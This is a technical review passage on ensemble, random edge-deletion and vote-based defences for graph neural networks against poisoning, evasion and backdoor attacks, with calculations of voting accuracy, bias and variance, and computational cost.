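Ioannidis and Giannakis had earlier learned weights for altered copies of the graph. Their adaptive network reads ten copies made by edge dithering. The copies have to stay fixed, because a weight learned for one copy would mean nothing if that copy changed. Each layer does the following for every node n:

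1. In each copy j, add up the representations of n's neighbours, which gives h_{n,j}. Neighbours several edges away can also contribute, with learned coefficients.
2. Mix the results from all the copies using learned weights R:

$$g_{n,i}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_{i,j,n}\,h_{n,j}$$

3. Transform the mixture with further learned weights, add a transformed version of the original features, and apply the nonlinearity.

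The last layer outputs one set of class probabilities per node, so there is no vote. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}+\mu_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}+\mu_2\,\rho(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{l}\big\|R^{(l)}\big\|_1$$

The first term is the classification error on the labelled nodes. The second is meant to make linked nodes' predictions similar, and the third limits the size of the network's weights to prevent overfitting. The last term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the absolute values of the mixing weights in every layer l, which pushes many of them to zero and leaves only some of the copies in use.

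Ioannidis and Giannakis expect copies with many false edges to raise the loss, so that training gives them less weight. This is plausible for a labelled node, because if nine of ten copies contain the node's false edge and push its prediction towards a wrong class, training can reduce the error by raising the tenth copy's weight and lowering the others. The sparsity penalty then removes weights that do little to reduce the error.

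However, all the nodes that Nettack targeted in the paper's experiments were test nodes, so training never used their labels. The paper allows either separate mixing weights for each node or one set for the whole graph, and both options are problematic for such nodes.

If each node has its own mixing weights, Cora needs 10 × 10 × 2,708 = 270,800 weights per layer. In the last layer, an unlabelled node's weights affect only its own prediction, so the classification error gives no signal for setting them. In earlier layers, they can affect nearby labelled nodes, which gives an indirect signal. The sparsity penalty shrinks the weights of both damaged and undamaged copies of the graph.

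If all nodes share one set of weights, each layer has only 100 weights, and every labelled node helps to set them. But the copies hardly differ in overall quality. If an attacker has inserted 180 edges and each copy keeps each edge with probability 0.9, a copy contains about 162 of the inserted edges, with a standard deviation of 4. There is therefore little reason to weight any copy more heavily, and shared weights can't favour one copy at one node and a different copy at another.

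The smoothness term covers unlabelled nodes, but as printed, minimising it favours different predictions for linked nodes when it should favour matching ones. The paper gives the term as Tr(ŶᵀA_jŶ), summed over the copies, where Ŷ holds the predictions and A_j is the adjacency matrix of copy j (1 for linked pairs and 0 for the rest). Two linked nodes add 2 to this sum if they have the same confident prediction, and nothing if their confident predictions differ. The standard measure replaces A_j with the Laplacian matrix D_j − A_j, where D_j has each node's number of edges on its diagonal. With this change, the linked pair adds nothing if the predictions match and 2 if they differ.

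Even the corrected term counts every copy equally, whatever the copy's mixing weights, so it does not distinguish damaged copies from the rest. A false edge that survives in nine copies pulls the target's prediction towards the false neighbour's prediction nine times. The term helps only because the true edges pull the other way and usually outnumber the false ones.

Ioannidis and Giannakis report the network's accuracy but not its learned weights, so it is unclear whether the network gave more weight to the less damaged copies. A builder can check this by attacking a graph, training the network on it, and comparing the weights of copies with and without the inserted edges.

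### One network trained on changing copies

DropEdge, the method of Rong and colleagues, needs only a small addition to ordinary training:

1. Delete a random share of the edges.
2. Recompute the weights that depend on each node's number of edges.
3. Compute the loss on this copy and update the network once.
4. Restore all the edges, then repeat with a new draw.

In a variant, each layer of the network gets its own random copy. The difference from an ensemble is easiest to see in what each procedure minimises. Writing G̃ for a random copy of the graph, θ for a network's weights and L for the training loss, DropEdge and an ensemble of independent networks solve

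$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\tilde G}\big[L(\theta,\tilde G)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_j^*=\arg\min_\theta\ L(\theta,\tilde G_j),\quad j=1,\dots,k$$

DropEdge trains one set of weights that works reasonably well on all the perturbed copies of the graph, whereas an ensemble trains a separate set for each of the k copies and combines their predictions by vote. *Distilling Influences to Mitigate Prediction Churn in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes the aim of DropEdge as mapping all the perturbed graphs to the same output. This regularises the network by discouraging it from relying on any particular edge. Xuanyuan et al. (2023), in *Shedding Light on Random Dropping and Oversmoothing*, classify DropEdge as data augmentation.

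Recent work has broadened the range of perturbations without changing this arrangement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, show that changing the edges, the features or the weights always ends up changing the network's internal representations. For edges, in a simplified first layer without the nonlinearity,

$$(A+\Delta_A)\,X\,W=A\,X\,W+\Delta_A\,X\,W$$

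so a change Δ_A to the edges amounts to adding Δ_A X W to the representations. They therefore perturb the representations directly while training one network. They tried both random noise and noise from a second network trained to cause errors. With their method, random noise gave the better accuracy in 11 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the trained noise in 10. These were unattacked graphs, so the near tie shows only that random noise is as good a regulariser as the costlier kind.

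Ordinary dropout sets random entries of the representations to zero during training. *Beyond Random Masking* shows that in a GCN this amounts to using a different random subgraph for each dimension of the representation. Many base networks already use dropout, so they may get part of the benefit of random subgraphs without an ensemble. Measuring what an ensemble adds therefore means comparing it with a single network that uses the same dropout.

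A single network can still produce several predictions to combine if it is run on several perturbed copies of the graph. Chen and colleagues do this in DropCONN, which favours edges between similar, well-connected nodes. During training, DropCONN draws a new copy for each layer at every step. At prediction time, it draws one copy per pass, uses it in all layers, and averages each node's probabilities over the passes that include the node. Without this averaging, DropCONN performed about as well against one or two Nettack changes, but increasingly worse than the averaged version as the number of changes grew.

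As with randomized smoothing, all of DropCONN's votes come from one set of weights, so they share any damage from poisoning.

### Which graph each network reads at prediction time

Training on altered copies does not settle which graph the networks should read when they make predictions. *Data Augmentation for Graph Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same distinction for edges chosen by a trained edge predictor: one of its two methods changes the graph for both training and prediction, the other only for training. The methods described here also differ:

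| Method | Networks | Graph in training | Graph at prediction | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-Ensemble | 100 | One fixed sample per network | Not stated | Average of probabilities |
| GEL | 2 to 6 | New silenced nodes every round | Full graph and features | No combining step given |
| Adaptive network | 1 | Ten fixed copies | The same ten copies | Learned mixture |
| DropEdge | 1 | New copy every step | Full graph | Single prediction |
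| DropCONN | 1 | New copy per layer and step | New copies | Average of probabilities |

Whether the networks predict from the full graph or from altered copies can decide whether a vote helps. For the Cora node with four true edges and one false one, predicting from the full graph puts the false edge in every network's input, even if that network was trained without it. The predictions can then differ only because the networks' weights differ. The earlier calculation that a majority of copies must lack the false edge, which required a p_keep below about 0.48, applies only if the networks also predict from altered copies.

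For GNN-Ensemble this leaves an important gap. Wei and colleagues attribute its robustness partly to using subgraphs for both learning and prediction, but their description of the prediction step only has each network evaluate the test node. If each network read its own 70% sample, any given test node would be missing from about 30 of the 100 samples and would get about 70 votes. Their attacks changed the graph after training, so it matters a great deal whether the networks read the whole attacked graph or samples of it. (The features leave no such choice, because a network trained on half of them can only read that half.)

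Reading the full graph also creates a mismatch with training. Rong and colleagues argue that random deletion leaves the expected neighbourhood summary unchanged once the weights are recomputed. This is not quite right for a layer that averages a node with its neighbours, because the node's link to itself always survives. Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks*, derived the exact expected weights. For a node with d edges, each deleted with probability q, they are

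$$w_{\text{self}}=\frac{1-q^{\,d+1}}{(1-q)(d+1)},\qquad w_{\text{neighbour}}=\frac{1-w_{\text{self}}}{d}$$

For the Cora node with five edges this gives:

| Graph | Weight on the node itself | Weight on each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Copies with p_keep = 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Copies with p_keep = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

At p_keep = 0.9, the difference between the weights in training and those on the full graph is negligible. At 0.4, the node's own features have 40% of the weight in training but only 17% if the network makes predictions on the full graph, while the false neighbour's weight rises from 12% to 17%. Singh and colleagues describe switching random deletion off at prediction time as common practice. This is reasonable when DropEdge is used as a regulariser, but an ensemble that relies on heavy deletion should normally keep it on.

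Each network can reuse its training copy for prediction under poisoning. Under evasion, the defender must make new copies by applying the same random rule to the attacked graph. Drawing several new copies per network makes the result depend less on chance, but each extra copy requires another pass through the network.

The best perturbation for prediction may not be the best one for training. *GATTA* (2026) averages predictions over altered copies of a graph to decide which nodes people should label next. Adding noise to the features improved its results by 0.69% on average, compared with only 0.03% for blanking features out. The paper's explanation is that blanking leaves gaps that spread from node to node. Combining noise with edge deletion gave the largest improvement, 1.12%. The results varied by about as much as these gains, and none of the tests involved an attacker, so this is only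 a weak reason to prefer edge deletion over silencing nodes when making predictions.

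## Estimating how much averaging can help

Every extra network adds computation, so a defender needs to know when adding more stops being useful. That depends on how much of the networks' error is random and how much is shared, because averaging reduces only the random part.

### Bias and variance

Take one test node in one given graph, and let p_j be the probability that network j assigns to the node's correct class. This number depends on two random choices: the network's initial weights and the perturbation that produced its copy of the graph. Over all possible choices it has a mean μ and a variance s², which measures how widely the networks scatter around the mean. A perfect prediction would be 1, and the expected squared error splits into two parts:

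$$\mathbb E\big[(1-p_j)^2\big]=(1-\mu)^2+s^2$$

The distance 1 − μ is the bias. An average of k such predictions has the same mean μ as a single one, so averaging can reduce the scatter but not the bias, however large k is. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) derives the result for bias for ensembles of randomised models in general.

### The variance of an average

Suppose each prediction has variance s² and every pair of predictions has correlation c. The variance of their sum consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to cs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

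$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\Big)=\frac{k\,s^2+k(k-1)\,c\,s^2}{k^2}=c\,s^2+\frac{(1-c)\,s^2}{k}$$

The second term shrinks toward zero as k grows, but the first does not depend on k. The table shows how much of a single network's variance remains after averaging.

| Correlation c | 5 networks | 10 networks | 100 networks | No limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
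| 0.3 | 44% | 37% | 30.7% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 64% | 60.4% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90.1% | 90% |

With c = 0.6, going from ten networks to a hundred removes only another 3.6% of the original variance, for ten times the computation.

Wei and colleagues write that, by the law of large numbers, the variance of GNN-Ensemble's generalisation error is "decreasing to zero" as they add networks. According to the formula, this requires c = 0, an assumption they call "unrealistic". *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), which introduced the method that GNN-Ensemble imitates, uses the same law to prove only that a forest's error rate converges to a limit as the forest grows, and that limit need not be zero.

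The claim holds in a narrow sense. *Random Forests*, a textbook chapter by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, points out that independently randomised models are uncorrelated at any given point once the training data are fixed. For one given graph, c is therefore zero and the scatter vanishes. However, this removes only the difference between one run of the ensemble and the next, and the ensemble still converges to μ, which may be wrong.

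The networks' errors become correlated when the graph varies too, for instance because the attacker might have chosen different edges. All the networks then share the errors caused by the particular graph they were given, and c is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the graph. This shared error counts as bias for a single graph and as correlated variance across many graphs, and adding networks doesn't remove it in either case.

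### How similar the errors of GNNs are

Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, trained 50 networks on each of seven unattacked graphs, changing only the random initial weights. Up to a third of the wrongly classified nodes differed from one run to another.

Their figures also give a correlation. Let ε be the error rate and d the share of one network's correct predictions that a second network gets wrong. Comparing errors across the nodes of a graph,

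$$c=1-\frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

For a GCN on Citeseer, ε was 30.9% and d was 3.6%, so c ≈ 0.88. Across all seven graphs and both architectures, c ranges from about 0.73 to 0.93. Some nodes are hard, and nearly every network gets them wrong. This fits a result from Wei and colleagues, who trained 100 networks on all of Cora's nodes and features. The ensemble's error rate was 20.3%, compared with 21.1% for a single network.

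Networks trained on different copies of the graph should have less in common than networks that differ only in their initial weights. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 ways of making GNNs differ, on 14 unattacked graphs. It measured disagreement as how often exactly one of two networks classified a node correctly. New random weights produced the least disagreement and different training data the most, with changes to settings and architecture in between. More disagreement generally meant a larger gain from combining the networks. Varying dropout was an easy option, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 nearly doubled the disagreement on one graph. The study varied the training nodes, not the edges, so its ranking is only indirect evidence for training on altered copies of the graph.

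Training networks on different data also makes each one less accurate. Deng and colleagues split the training nodes at random between two networks. Compared with a network trained on all the training nodes, these were on average 1.0 percentage points less accurate on a graph of computer science papers and 10.9 points less accurate on a graph of Amazon products. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) describes the same trade-off for decision trees, where extra randomness makes the trees less correlated but can increase the bias of each.

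Breiman's upper bound on a forest's error rate puts the two effects into one formula:

$$\text{error}\le\frac{\bar\rho\,(1-g^2)}{g^2}$$

Here g is the average margin, meaning the share of votes for the right class minus the share for the strongest wrong class, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the margins of individual members. With two classes and members that are 80% accurate, g is 0.6 and the factor multiplying ρ̄ is 1.8. If heavier edge deletion lowered the members' accuracy to 70%, g would be 0.4 and the factor would be 5.3. The correlation would then have to fall by two thirds to keep the bound unchanged. Breiman warns that the bound is probably loose, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting an error rate.

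### A false edge as a shared bias

An attacker's edge is in the graph from which the defender draws every copy, so it shifts the mean μ itself. Return to the Cora node with four true edges and one inserted edge. Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives the right one a probability of 0.9 if its copy lacks the false edge and 0.2 if its copy contains it. The mean is then

$$\mu=0.2\,p_{\text{keep}}+0.9\,(1-p_{\text{keep}})$$

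At p_keep = 0.9 this is 0.27. Single networks vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.21, so about one in ten gets the node right. An average of 100 networks has a standard deviation of 0.02 and is practically certain to be wrong. Averaging therefore makes the ensemble worse than a single network at this node, because it removes the random variation that sometimes led to a correct prediction.

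At p_keep = 0.4 the mean is 0.62, so averaging enough networks gives the right answer. The extra networks help only because the lower p_keep has moved the mean to the correct side of 0.5. Giving more weight to undamaged copies or adding a network that doesn't use the edges would also move the mean.

According to the textbook chapter, averaging over resampled data helps highly nonlinear models, such as decision trees, but doesn't change a linear estimate such as a sample mean. For the same reason, averaging the neighbour averages from many copies of the graph returns the attacked value.

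### Counting the votes

A majority vote allows an exact calculation. Assume that a copy gives the wrong class if it contains the false edge and the right class otherwise, and that an odd number k of networks each read their own independently drawn copy. The vote is right if more than half of the copies lack the edge:

$$\Pr(\text{vote is right})=\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,(1-p_{\text{keep}})^{i}\;p_{\text{keep}}^{\,k-i}$$

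| p_keep | Vote right, 11 copies | Vote right, 101 copies | Copies that lose all four true edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03% | practically 0% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 98% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 92% | over 99.9% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 99% | over 99.9% | 41% |

At 0.9, the value from edge dithering, the vote almost always fails. At 0.4 it usually succeeds, and a hundred copies work much better than ten, but 13% of the copies have none of the true edges.

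*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves, for independent models in general, that if an attack fools each model less than half the time, the chance that it defeats a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of models. If the attack fools each model more than half the time, the chance that the vote survives falls exponentially instead.

### Where the calculation breaks down

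The first weak point is that the table counts copies in which the paper has lost every edge as correct. These make up 8% of the copies at p_keep = 0.4. In them, the network can use only the paper's words, so it will tend to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. If that answer is wrong, only 52% of the copies are correct, and the chance that the vote is correct drops from 75% to 56% with 11 copies and from 98% to 67% with 101. This is a serious problem on Cora, where a network without edges classifies only 55% of the papers correctly.

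The calculation also assumes a single false edge. If the attacker has inserted b edges and any one of them is enough to flip a copy, most copies are clean only when

$$p_{\text{keep}}<1-2^{-1/b}$$

The limit is 0.5 for one false edge, 0.29 for two and 0.11 for six, which is Nettack's full budget on a four-edge node. At 0.11, about 63% of the copies lose all four true edges, so voting over random deletions is unlikely to stop an attack of that size. Voting can be more effective if the attacker needs several of the six edges at once to change the prediction.

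The calculation is too pessimistic in that a false edge can weaken a prediction without flipping it. It is also too optimistic, because it treats every copy without the false edge as correct even though deleting many edges damages the networks in other ways. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) divided the edges of Cora-ML among separate networks. With more than about 30 networks, their combined accuracy on the unattacked graph fell below that of an MLP that ignored the edges. Each network then had about 3% of the edges, far fewer than at p_keep = 0.4, but accuracy presumably starts to fall well before so many edges are removed.

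*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports results that allow a rough check. The paper studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker links a small group of nodes, the trigger, to some training nodes and labels those training nodes with a target class. The network learns to associate the trigger with that class, so the attacker can later cause other nodes to be misclassified by attaching triggers to them. One of the defences tested was randomized smoothing with random edge deletion. The table gives the range over three attacks on Cora.

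| Share of edges deleted | Attack success | Accuracy on clean nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GCN) | 98–99% | 83% |
| 50% | 51–54% | 70–73% |
| 70% | 41–47% | 67–70% |
| 80% | 34–38% | 65–66% |

At 50% deletion, the calculation predicts that half of the attacks succeed, and about half did. At 80%, it predicts that almost none succeed, but more than a third did. Even a single copy would keep a given trigger edge only 20% of the time, so surviving trigger edges can't explain all of these successes. The network probably misclassified some of the nodes because too few edges were left, and happened to assign them to the target class. Using one set of weights, trained on the poisoned graph, for all the votes may also have contributed.

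Results were better on PubMed, where deleting 80% of the edges reduced attack success to 25–28% with no loss of accuracy on clean nodes, presumably because the node features are informative enough without the edges. A defender should therefore treat the calculated success rates as optimistic for heavy deletion, especially on graphs like Cora that depend on their edges.

### Networks that fail on different nodes

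If random copies leave too much shared error, a defender can combine networks of different kinds. However, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Calibrated Co-Training*, found that combining two standard architectures gives little protection. They combined GCNs with graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and attacked Cora with Metattack. Both architectures aggregate information over the same poisoned edges, and the attack transferred well from one to the other, so the ensemble lost accuracy along with its members.

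Their alternative was to pair a network that relies on the edges with one that uses only the features. In each round of training, each network labels the nodes it is most confident about, usually 250, and these nodes join the training set for both. At the end, the ensemble averages the two predictions. One of the feature-based networks was a GCN that ignored the real edges and linked each paper to the 50 papers with the most similar words.

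| Cora | Unattacked | 20% of edges changed |
|---|---|---|
| GCN on the real edges | 83.5% | 59.6% |
| GCN on word-similarity edges | 71.1% | unaffected |
| The two trained together | 84.3% | 76.9% |

On the attacked graph, the pair was more accurate than either network alone, which is possible only because the two networks fail on different nodes. Exchanging labels also helped, since the average of two such networks was clearly less accurate without it, particularly on attacked graphs.

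The β-GNN of Aslan and colleagues, which combines a GNN and an MLP without exchanging labels, shows the same pattern. On their most heavily attacked version of Cora, the GCN scored 58.7%, the MLP 63.3% and the combination 68.6%. On the unattacked graph, the combination scored 83.2%, slightly less than the GCN's 83.6%. Deng and colleagues' results without any attack are consistent with this. Among networks of different depths, the one with no graph layers disagreed most with the rest.

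Adding one network that ignores the edges may therefore help more than doubling the number of networks, k, trained on altered copies of the graph. The added network would need a substantial weight, since one vote among 101 rarely changes the outcome. None of these studies tested such a mixture with networks trained on randomly perturbed copies.

### Disagreement as a warning

The scatter that averaging removes also contains information. In the two-class example above, the variance of a single network's prediction at the attacked node is

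$$s^2=p_{\text{keep}}\,(1-p_{\text{keep}})\,(0.9-0.2)^2$$

The variance due to randomly deleting one edge is largest at p_keep = 0.5. At an unattacked node, losing one edge might change the probability only from 0.90 to 0.85, and the variance due to that edge would be about 200 times smaller than at the attacked node. High variance under random deletion therefore suggests that a prediction depends on very few edges.

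Zhang and colleagues built their own defence, RIGBD, on this idea:

1. Train a network on the poisoned graph, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Make K copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability β, and run the network on each.
3. Score each training node by how far its predictions on the copies differ from its prediction on the full graph.
4. Rank the nodes by score. The label of the top node is taken as the attacker's target class, and the nodes above a threshold are treated as poisoned. The threshold is set where two consecutive nodes in the ranking have other labels.
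5. Train a new network, penalising it for assigning the flagged nodes to the target class.

The score in step 3 adds up a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$S_i=\sum_{m=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,p_i^{(m)}\big)$$

The scoring network leaves out each node's link to itself because that link's weight would grow as edges are deleted, which would change the predictions of clean nodes too.

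With K = 10 and β = 0.5, poisoned nodes on Cora had an average score of 12.7, while clean nodes with one to three edges averaged between 0.5 and 0.7. The gap was narrower on graphs where linked nodes tend to differ. For example, on Texas, a small graph of web pages, poisoned nodes averaged 4.1, while clean nodes with few edges averaged up to 1.5.

The main experiments used K = 20. On Cora, RIGBD found 91% to 100% of the poisoned training nodes, depending on the attack, and at least 94% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. Attack success fell to nearly zero, and accuracy on clean nodes was between 83.7% and 85.2%. The paper says that RIGBD always found more than 80% of the poisoned nodes, but its results include a case on Flickr, a graph of images, where it found 69.5%. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) uses RIGBD as one of three representative defences for comparison.

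Deleting edges at random also has an advantage over testing them one at a time. If two edges connect the trigger to its target, removing only one barely changes the prediction because the other is still in place. Random deletion with β = 0.5 removes both in a quarter of the copies.

Detection depends on the number of copies. With only two copies and β = 0.1, a trigger edge is missing from at least one copy with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. In that setting, RIGBD found about 17% of the poisoned nodes on a large citation graph. Attack success was still only 1.9%, because the final training step trained the network to resist similar triggers. Simply removing the flagged nodes and retraining left attack success at around 80%.

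An ensemble trained on altered copies of the graph already produces the k predictions needed to measure disagreement, so a defender can record the disagreement at each node before combining the predictions. This is most useful where the vote gives the wrong label. At p_keep = 0.9, about ten of 100 networks would differ from the majority at the example node, too few to change the result but enough to flag the node for a closer look.

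Disagreement is a less reliable sign of a Nettack attack than of a backdoor. A backdoor makes the network unusually sensitive to one trigger, and the poisoned nodes share a label that helps to identify them. Nettack's targets have no trigger or shared label. Ordinary training also produces disagreement. In Klabunde and Lemmerich's experiments, two GCNs that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 1.6% to 10.5% of nodes, depending on the graph. They were less likely to disagree on central nodes, so the poorly connected nodes that are easiest to attack also tend to be unstable without an attack. The threshold for raising an alarm should therefore be based on clean nodes with a similar number of edges.

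## Counting the extra computation

A defender who trains k networks pays for k trainings, and then for k predictions whenever the system classifies something. Running several trainings at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work. If one training takes t seconds and w networks can train at the same time, then

$$\text{total work}=k\,t,\qquad \text{elapsed time}=\lceil k/w\rceil\,t$$

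With 100 networks and eight graphics cards, the defender waits for 13 trainings but still pays for 100.

### Training time

Sampling makes each network's job smaller, so the true multiple can be less than k. Wei and colleagues give formulas for three types of base network. The most informative is for Cluster-GCN, a GNN that trains on one cluster of nodes at a time. The first expression is the training work for a single network and the second is for GNN-Ensemble:

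$$l\,m\,d+l\,n\,d^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad k\left(l\,\alpha^{*}m\,\beta d+l\,\alpha n\,(\beta d)^2\right)$$

Here l is the number of layers, m the number of edges, n the number of nodes and d the number of features per node. Each network receives a share α of the nodes, a share α* of the edges and a share β of the features. The first term in each expression is the computation for summing the neighbours' features, since every edge carries d numbers in every layer. The second is for the feature transformation, which multiplies each node's d numbers by a d × d weight matrix.

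For GraphSAGE, the base network in most of their experiments, the formulas have only a transformation term:

$$r^{\,l}\,n\,d^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad k\,r^{\,l}\,\alpha n\,(\beta d)^2$$

GraphSAGE samples r neighbours per node in each layer, so a prediction with l layers uses about r^l nodes. The third network, FastGCN, samples a total of r nodes in each layer, so a prediction uses r·l nodes instead.

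In GNN-Ensemble's main setting, k = 100, α = 0.7 and β = 0.5. The transformation term is then

$$k\,\alpha\,\beta^2=100\times0.7\times0.25=17.5$$

times that of one network, not 100 times. The saving comes mostly from β, which the formula squares because it assumes that every layer is as wide as the input. Halving the features would then halve both sides of the weight table.

The networks in the experiments did not work like this. Their hidden layers had 256 units however many features they received, so halving the features halves only one side of the first table and leaves the later tables unchanged. The other parts of the work therefore shrink less:

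| Part of the work | Multiple | With GNN-Ensemble's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature transformation, published formula | kαβ² | 17.5 |
| Adding up neighbours' input features | kα²β | 24.5 |
| Transforming input features to a fixed width | kαβ | 35 |
| Adding up neighbours in hidden layers | kα² | 49 |
| Transforming hidden layers | kα | 70 |
| Fixed cost of each training step | k | 100 |

(With node sampling, α* is α², or 0.49.)

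For Cora, a three-layer network with all 1,433 features needs 1,433 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 7 ≈ 434,000 multiplications per node for one set of weight tables. With 716 features, it needs about 251,000. A hundred of these smaller networks, each run on 70% of the nodes, do about 40 times the transformation work of one full network. For PubMed, which has only 500 features, the multiple is 47.

On small graphs even these figures are optimistic, because arithmetic takes up little of the training time. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) reports 5.1 milliseconds per pass through the training data (an epoch) for a GCN on Cora-ML. The first layer's transformation takes about 520 million multiplications, which their graphics card could in principle finish in about 0.1 milliseconds. Most of the 5.1 milliseconds is probably the fixed time needed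 to start each operation, which sampling doesn't reduce. A defender should therefore expect close to 100 times the training time on a graph like Cora, and expect sampling to save much time only on much larger graphs. Training several small networks together on one card would spread the fixed time across them.

Wei and colleagues give only formulas, not measured running times, and so does *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Ensemble Learning*, the paper that introduced GEL. Timings of single networks in *Talos* (2024) indicate the scale. A plain GCN took 0.63 seconds on Cora and 8.12 seconds on Computers, a larger graph of products. At that rate, 100 GCNs run one after another would take about a minute on Cora and about 14 minutes on Computers.

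This is not extreme compared with other defences. In the same comparison, GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes, took 47 seconds on Cora and 22 minutes on Computers. Pro-GNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph together with the network, took 16 minutes on Cora and did not finish on Computers within the time limit.

### Training time for linked networks

GEL has a different cost structure, because each of its networks spreads the features over the graph first and only then classifies them. With s propagation steps, h hidden units and C classes, one round of training takes on the order of

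$$k\left[\,s\,d\,(n+m)+n\,h\,(d+C)\right]$$

operations. The first term is the propagation, in which every node and edge carries d numbers at each step. The second is the classifier, which turns d features into h hidden values and those into C class scores.

With the published settings for Cora (s = 8, h = 32), each network needs about 93 million operations for propagation and about 125 million for classification, so all six networks together need about 1.3 billion. PubMed has seven times as many nodes but needs only about 0.95 billion operations, because GEL uses two networks and five propagation steps there.

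A model that spreads features across the graph before classifying them can normally do the spreading once and reuse the result in every round. GEL must repeat this step each round because it masks different nodes each time.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement, the training time of Feng and colleagues' node-silencing network. This network has the same two stages, and the benchmark allowed two to four silenced copies per training step, so its workload is similar to that of a small GEL. Training took 6.5 seconds on Cora and 93 seconds on PubMed. Only two of the nine defences compared were slower on either graph.

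Linking the networks also limits how much time parallel training can save. A hundred machines could train GNN-Ensemble's networks in the time the slowest network takes. GEL's networks can also run on separate machines, but they must exchange predictions in every round. The amount of data is small, about 19,000 probabilities (2,708 × 7) per network on Cora, but every network has to wait for the slowest in each round. GEL's parallel variant avoids most of this by training all but the last network independently, so it takes roughly as long as two trainings.

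### The cost of inserting edges

Deleting edges makes a copy cheaper to process, but inserting them can make it much more expensive. A graph with n nodes and m edges has n(n − 1)/2 − m unlinked pairs, so a copy gains on average

$$p_{\text{add}}\left(\frac{n(n-1)}{2}-m\right)$$

edges. The table uses the settings from edge dithering, p_keep = 0.9 and p_add = 0.001. The last row is an invented graph with a million nodes and four edges per node.

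| Graph | Real edges | Real edges kept | Edges inserted | Size of copy relative to given graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5,429 | 4,886 | 3,660 | 1.6 times |
| PubMed | 44,338 | 39,904 | 194,000 | 5.3 times |
| A million nodes | 2 million | 1.8 million | 500 million | 251 times |

The number of unlinked pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, while the number of real edges usually grows only in proportion to it. A fixed insertion rate therefore swamps any sufficiently large graph. To keep the inserted edges at a share ρ of the real ones, the defender needs

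$$p_{\text{add}}\approx\frac{2\rho\,m}{n(n-1)}$$

For ρ = 10%, this is about 0.00015 on Cora, 0.000023 on PubMed and 0.0000004 on the million-node graph. Geisler and colleagues note that using the same probability for insertion and deletion in randomized smoothing would remove few edges and add comparatively many. They used 0.4 for deletion and 0.001 for insertion. Even at those rates, a copy of PubMed would contain about seven random edges for every real one.

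The extra edges slow training more for some base networks than for others. A GCN does little work per edge, whereas a GAT computes a weight for each one. Geisler and colleagues timed both with and without a preprocessing step that gives nodes many more neighbours. On Cora-ML, the GCN's time per epoch rose from 5.1 to 7.1 milliseconds and the GAT's from 15.2 to 65.6. These figures include the time for preprocessing, spread over 200 epochs, which can account for at most 2 milliseconds of either increase.

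Their own defence replaces the neighbour average with a robust one that compares every pair of neighbours, so its computation grows with the square of the neighbourhood size. At p_add = 0.001, the average PubMed node gains enough random neighbours to require roughly 20 times as many comparisons, although the defence can limit this number by using only the neighbours with the largest weights.

Making the copies also takes time. Drawing a random number for every unlinked pair would take 194 million draws for each PubMed copy. It is much faster to draw the number of insertions first and then pick that many pairs at random.

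### Prediction time

Each prediction needs one pass through every network, so an ensemble of k networks does about k times the computation of a single network. If the defender classifies a fixed graph once, this computation is negligible compared with training. In a system that classifies continually, such as a fraud detector, it recurs with every update.

GNN-Ensemble's paper doesn't specify whether the networks use the whole graph when they predict. If they do, sampling nodes no longer reduces the computation, and by the published formula the transformation work is 25 times that of one network instead of 17.5. GEL's networks all use the same full features at prediction time, so GEL can spread the features once and share the result. On Cora this reduces the work of a prediction from about 1.3 billion operations to 840 million.

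A cheaper way to get k votes is to run k perturbed copies through a single trained network, as randomized smoothing does. An epoch of training includes a forward pass (computing predictions) and a backward pass (computing how to change the weights), so one prediction costs less than one epoch. With 200 epochs per training, 100 votes cost:

- for 100 separately trained networks, 100 × 200 = 20,000 epochs plus 100 passes;
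- for one network run on 100 copies, 200 epochs plus 100 passes, which is less than 300 epochs.

The single network therefore needs at least 67 times less computation. Proving a guarantee by smoothing takes far more than 100 passes, because it requires precise estimates of the vote shares. Even so, 10,000 passes at less than 5.1 milliseconds each would take under 51 seconds on Cora-ML, plus the time to draw the copies. Training 100 GCNs for 200 epochs each would take about 102 seconds.

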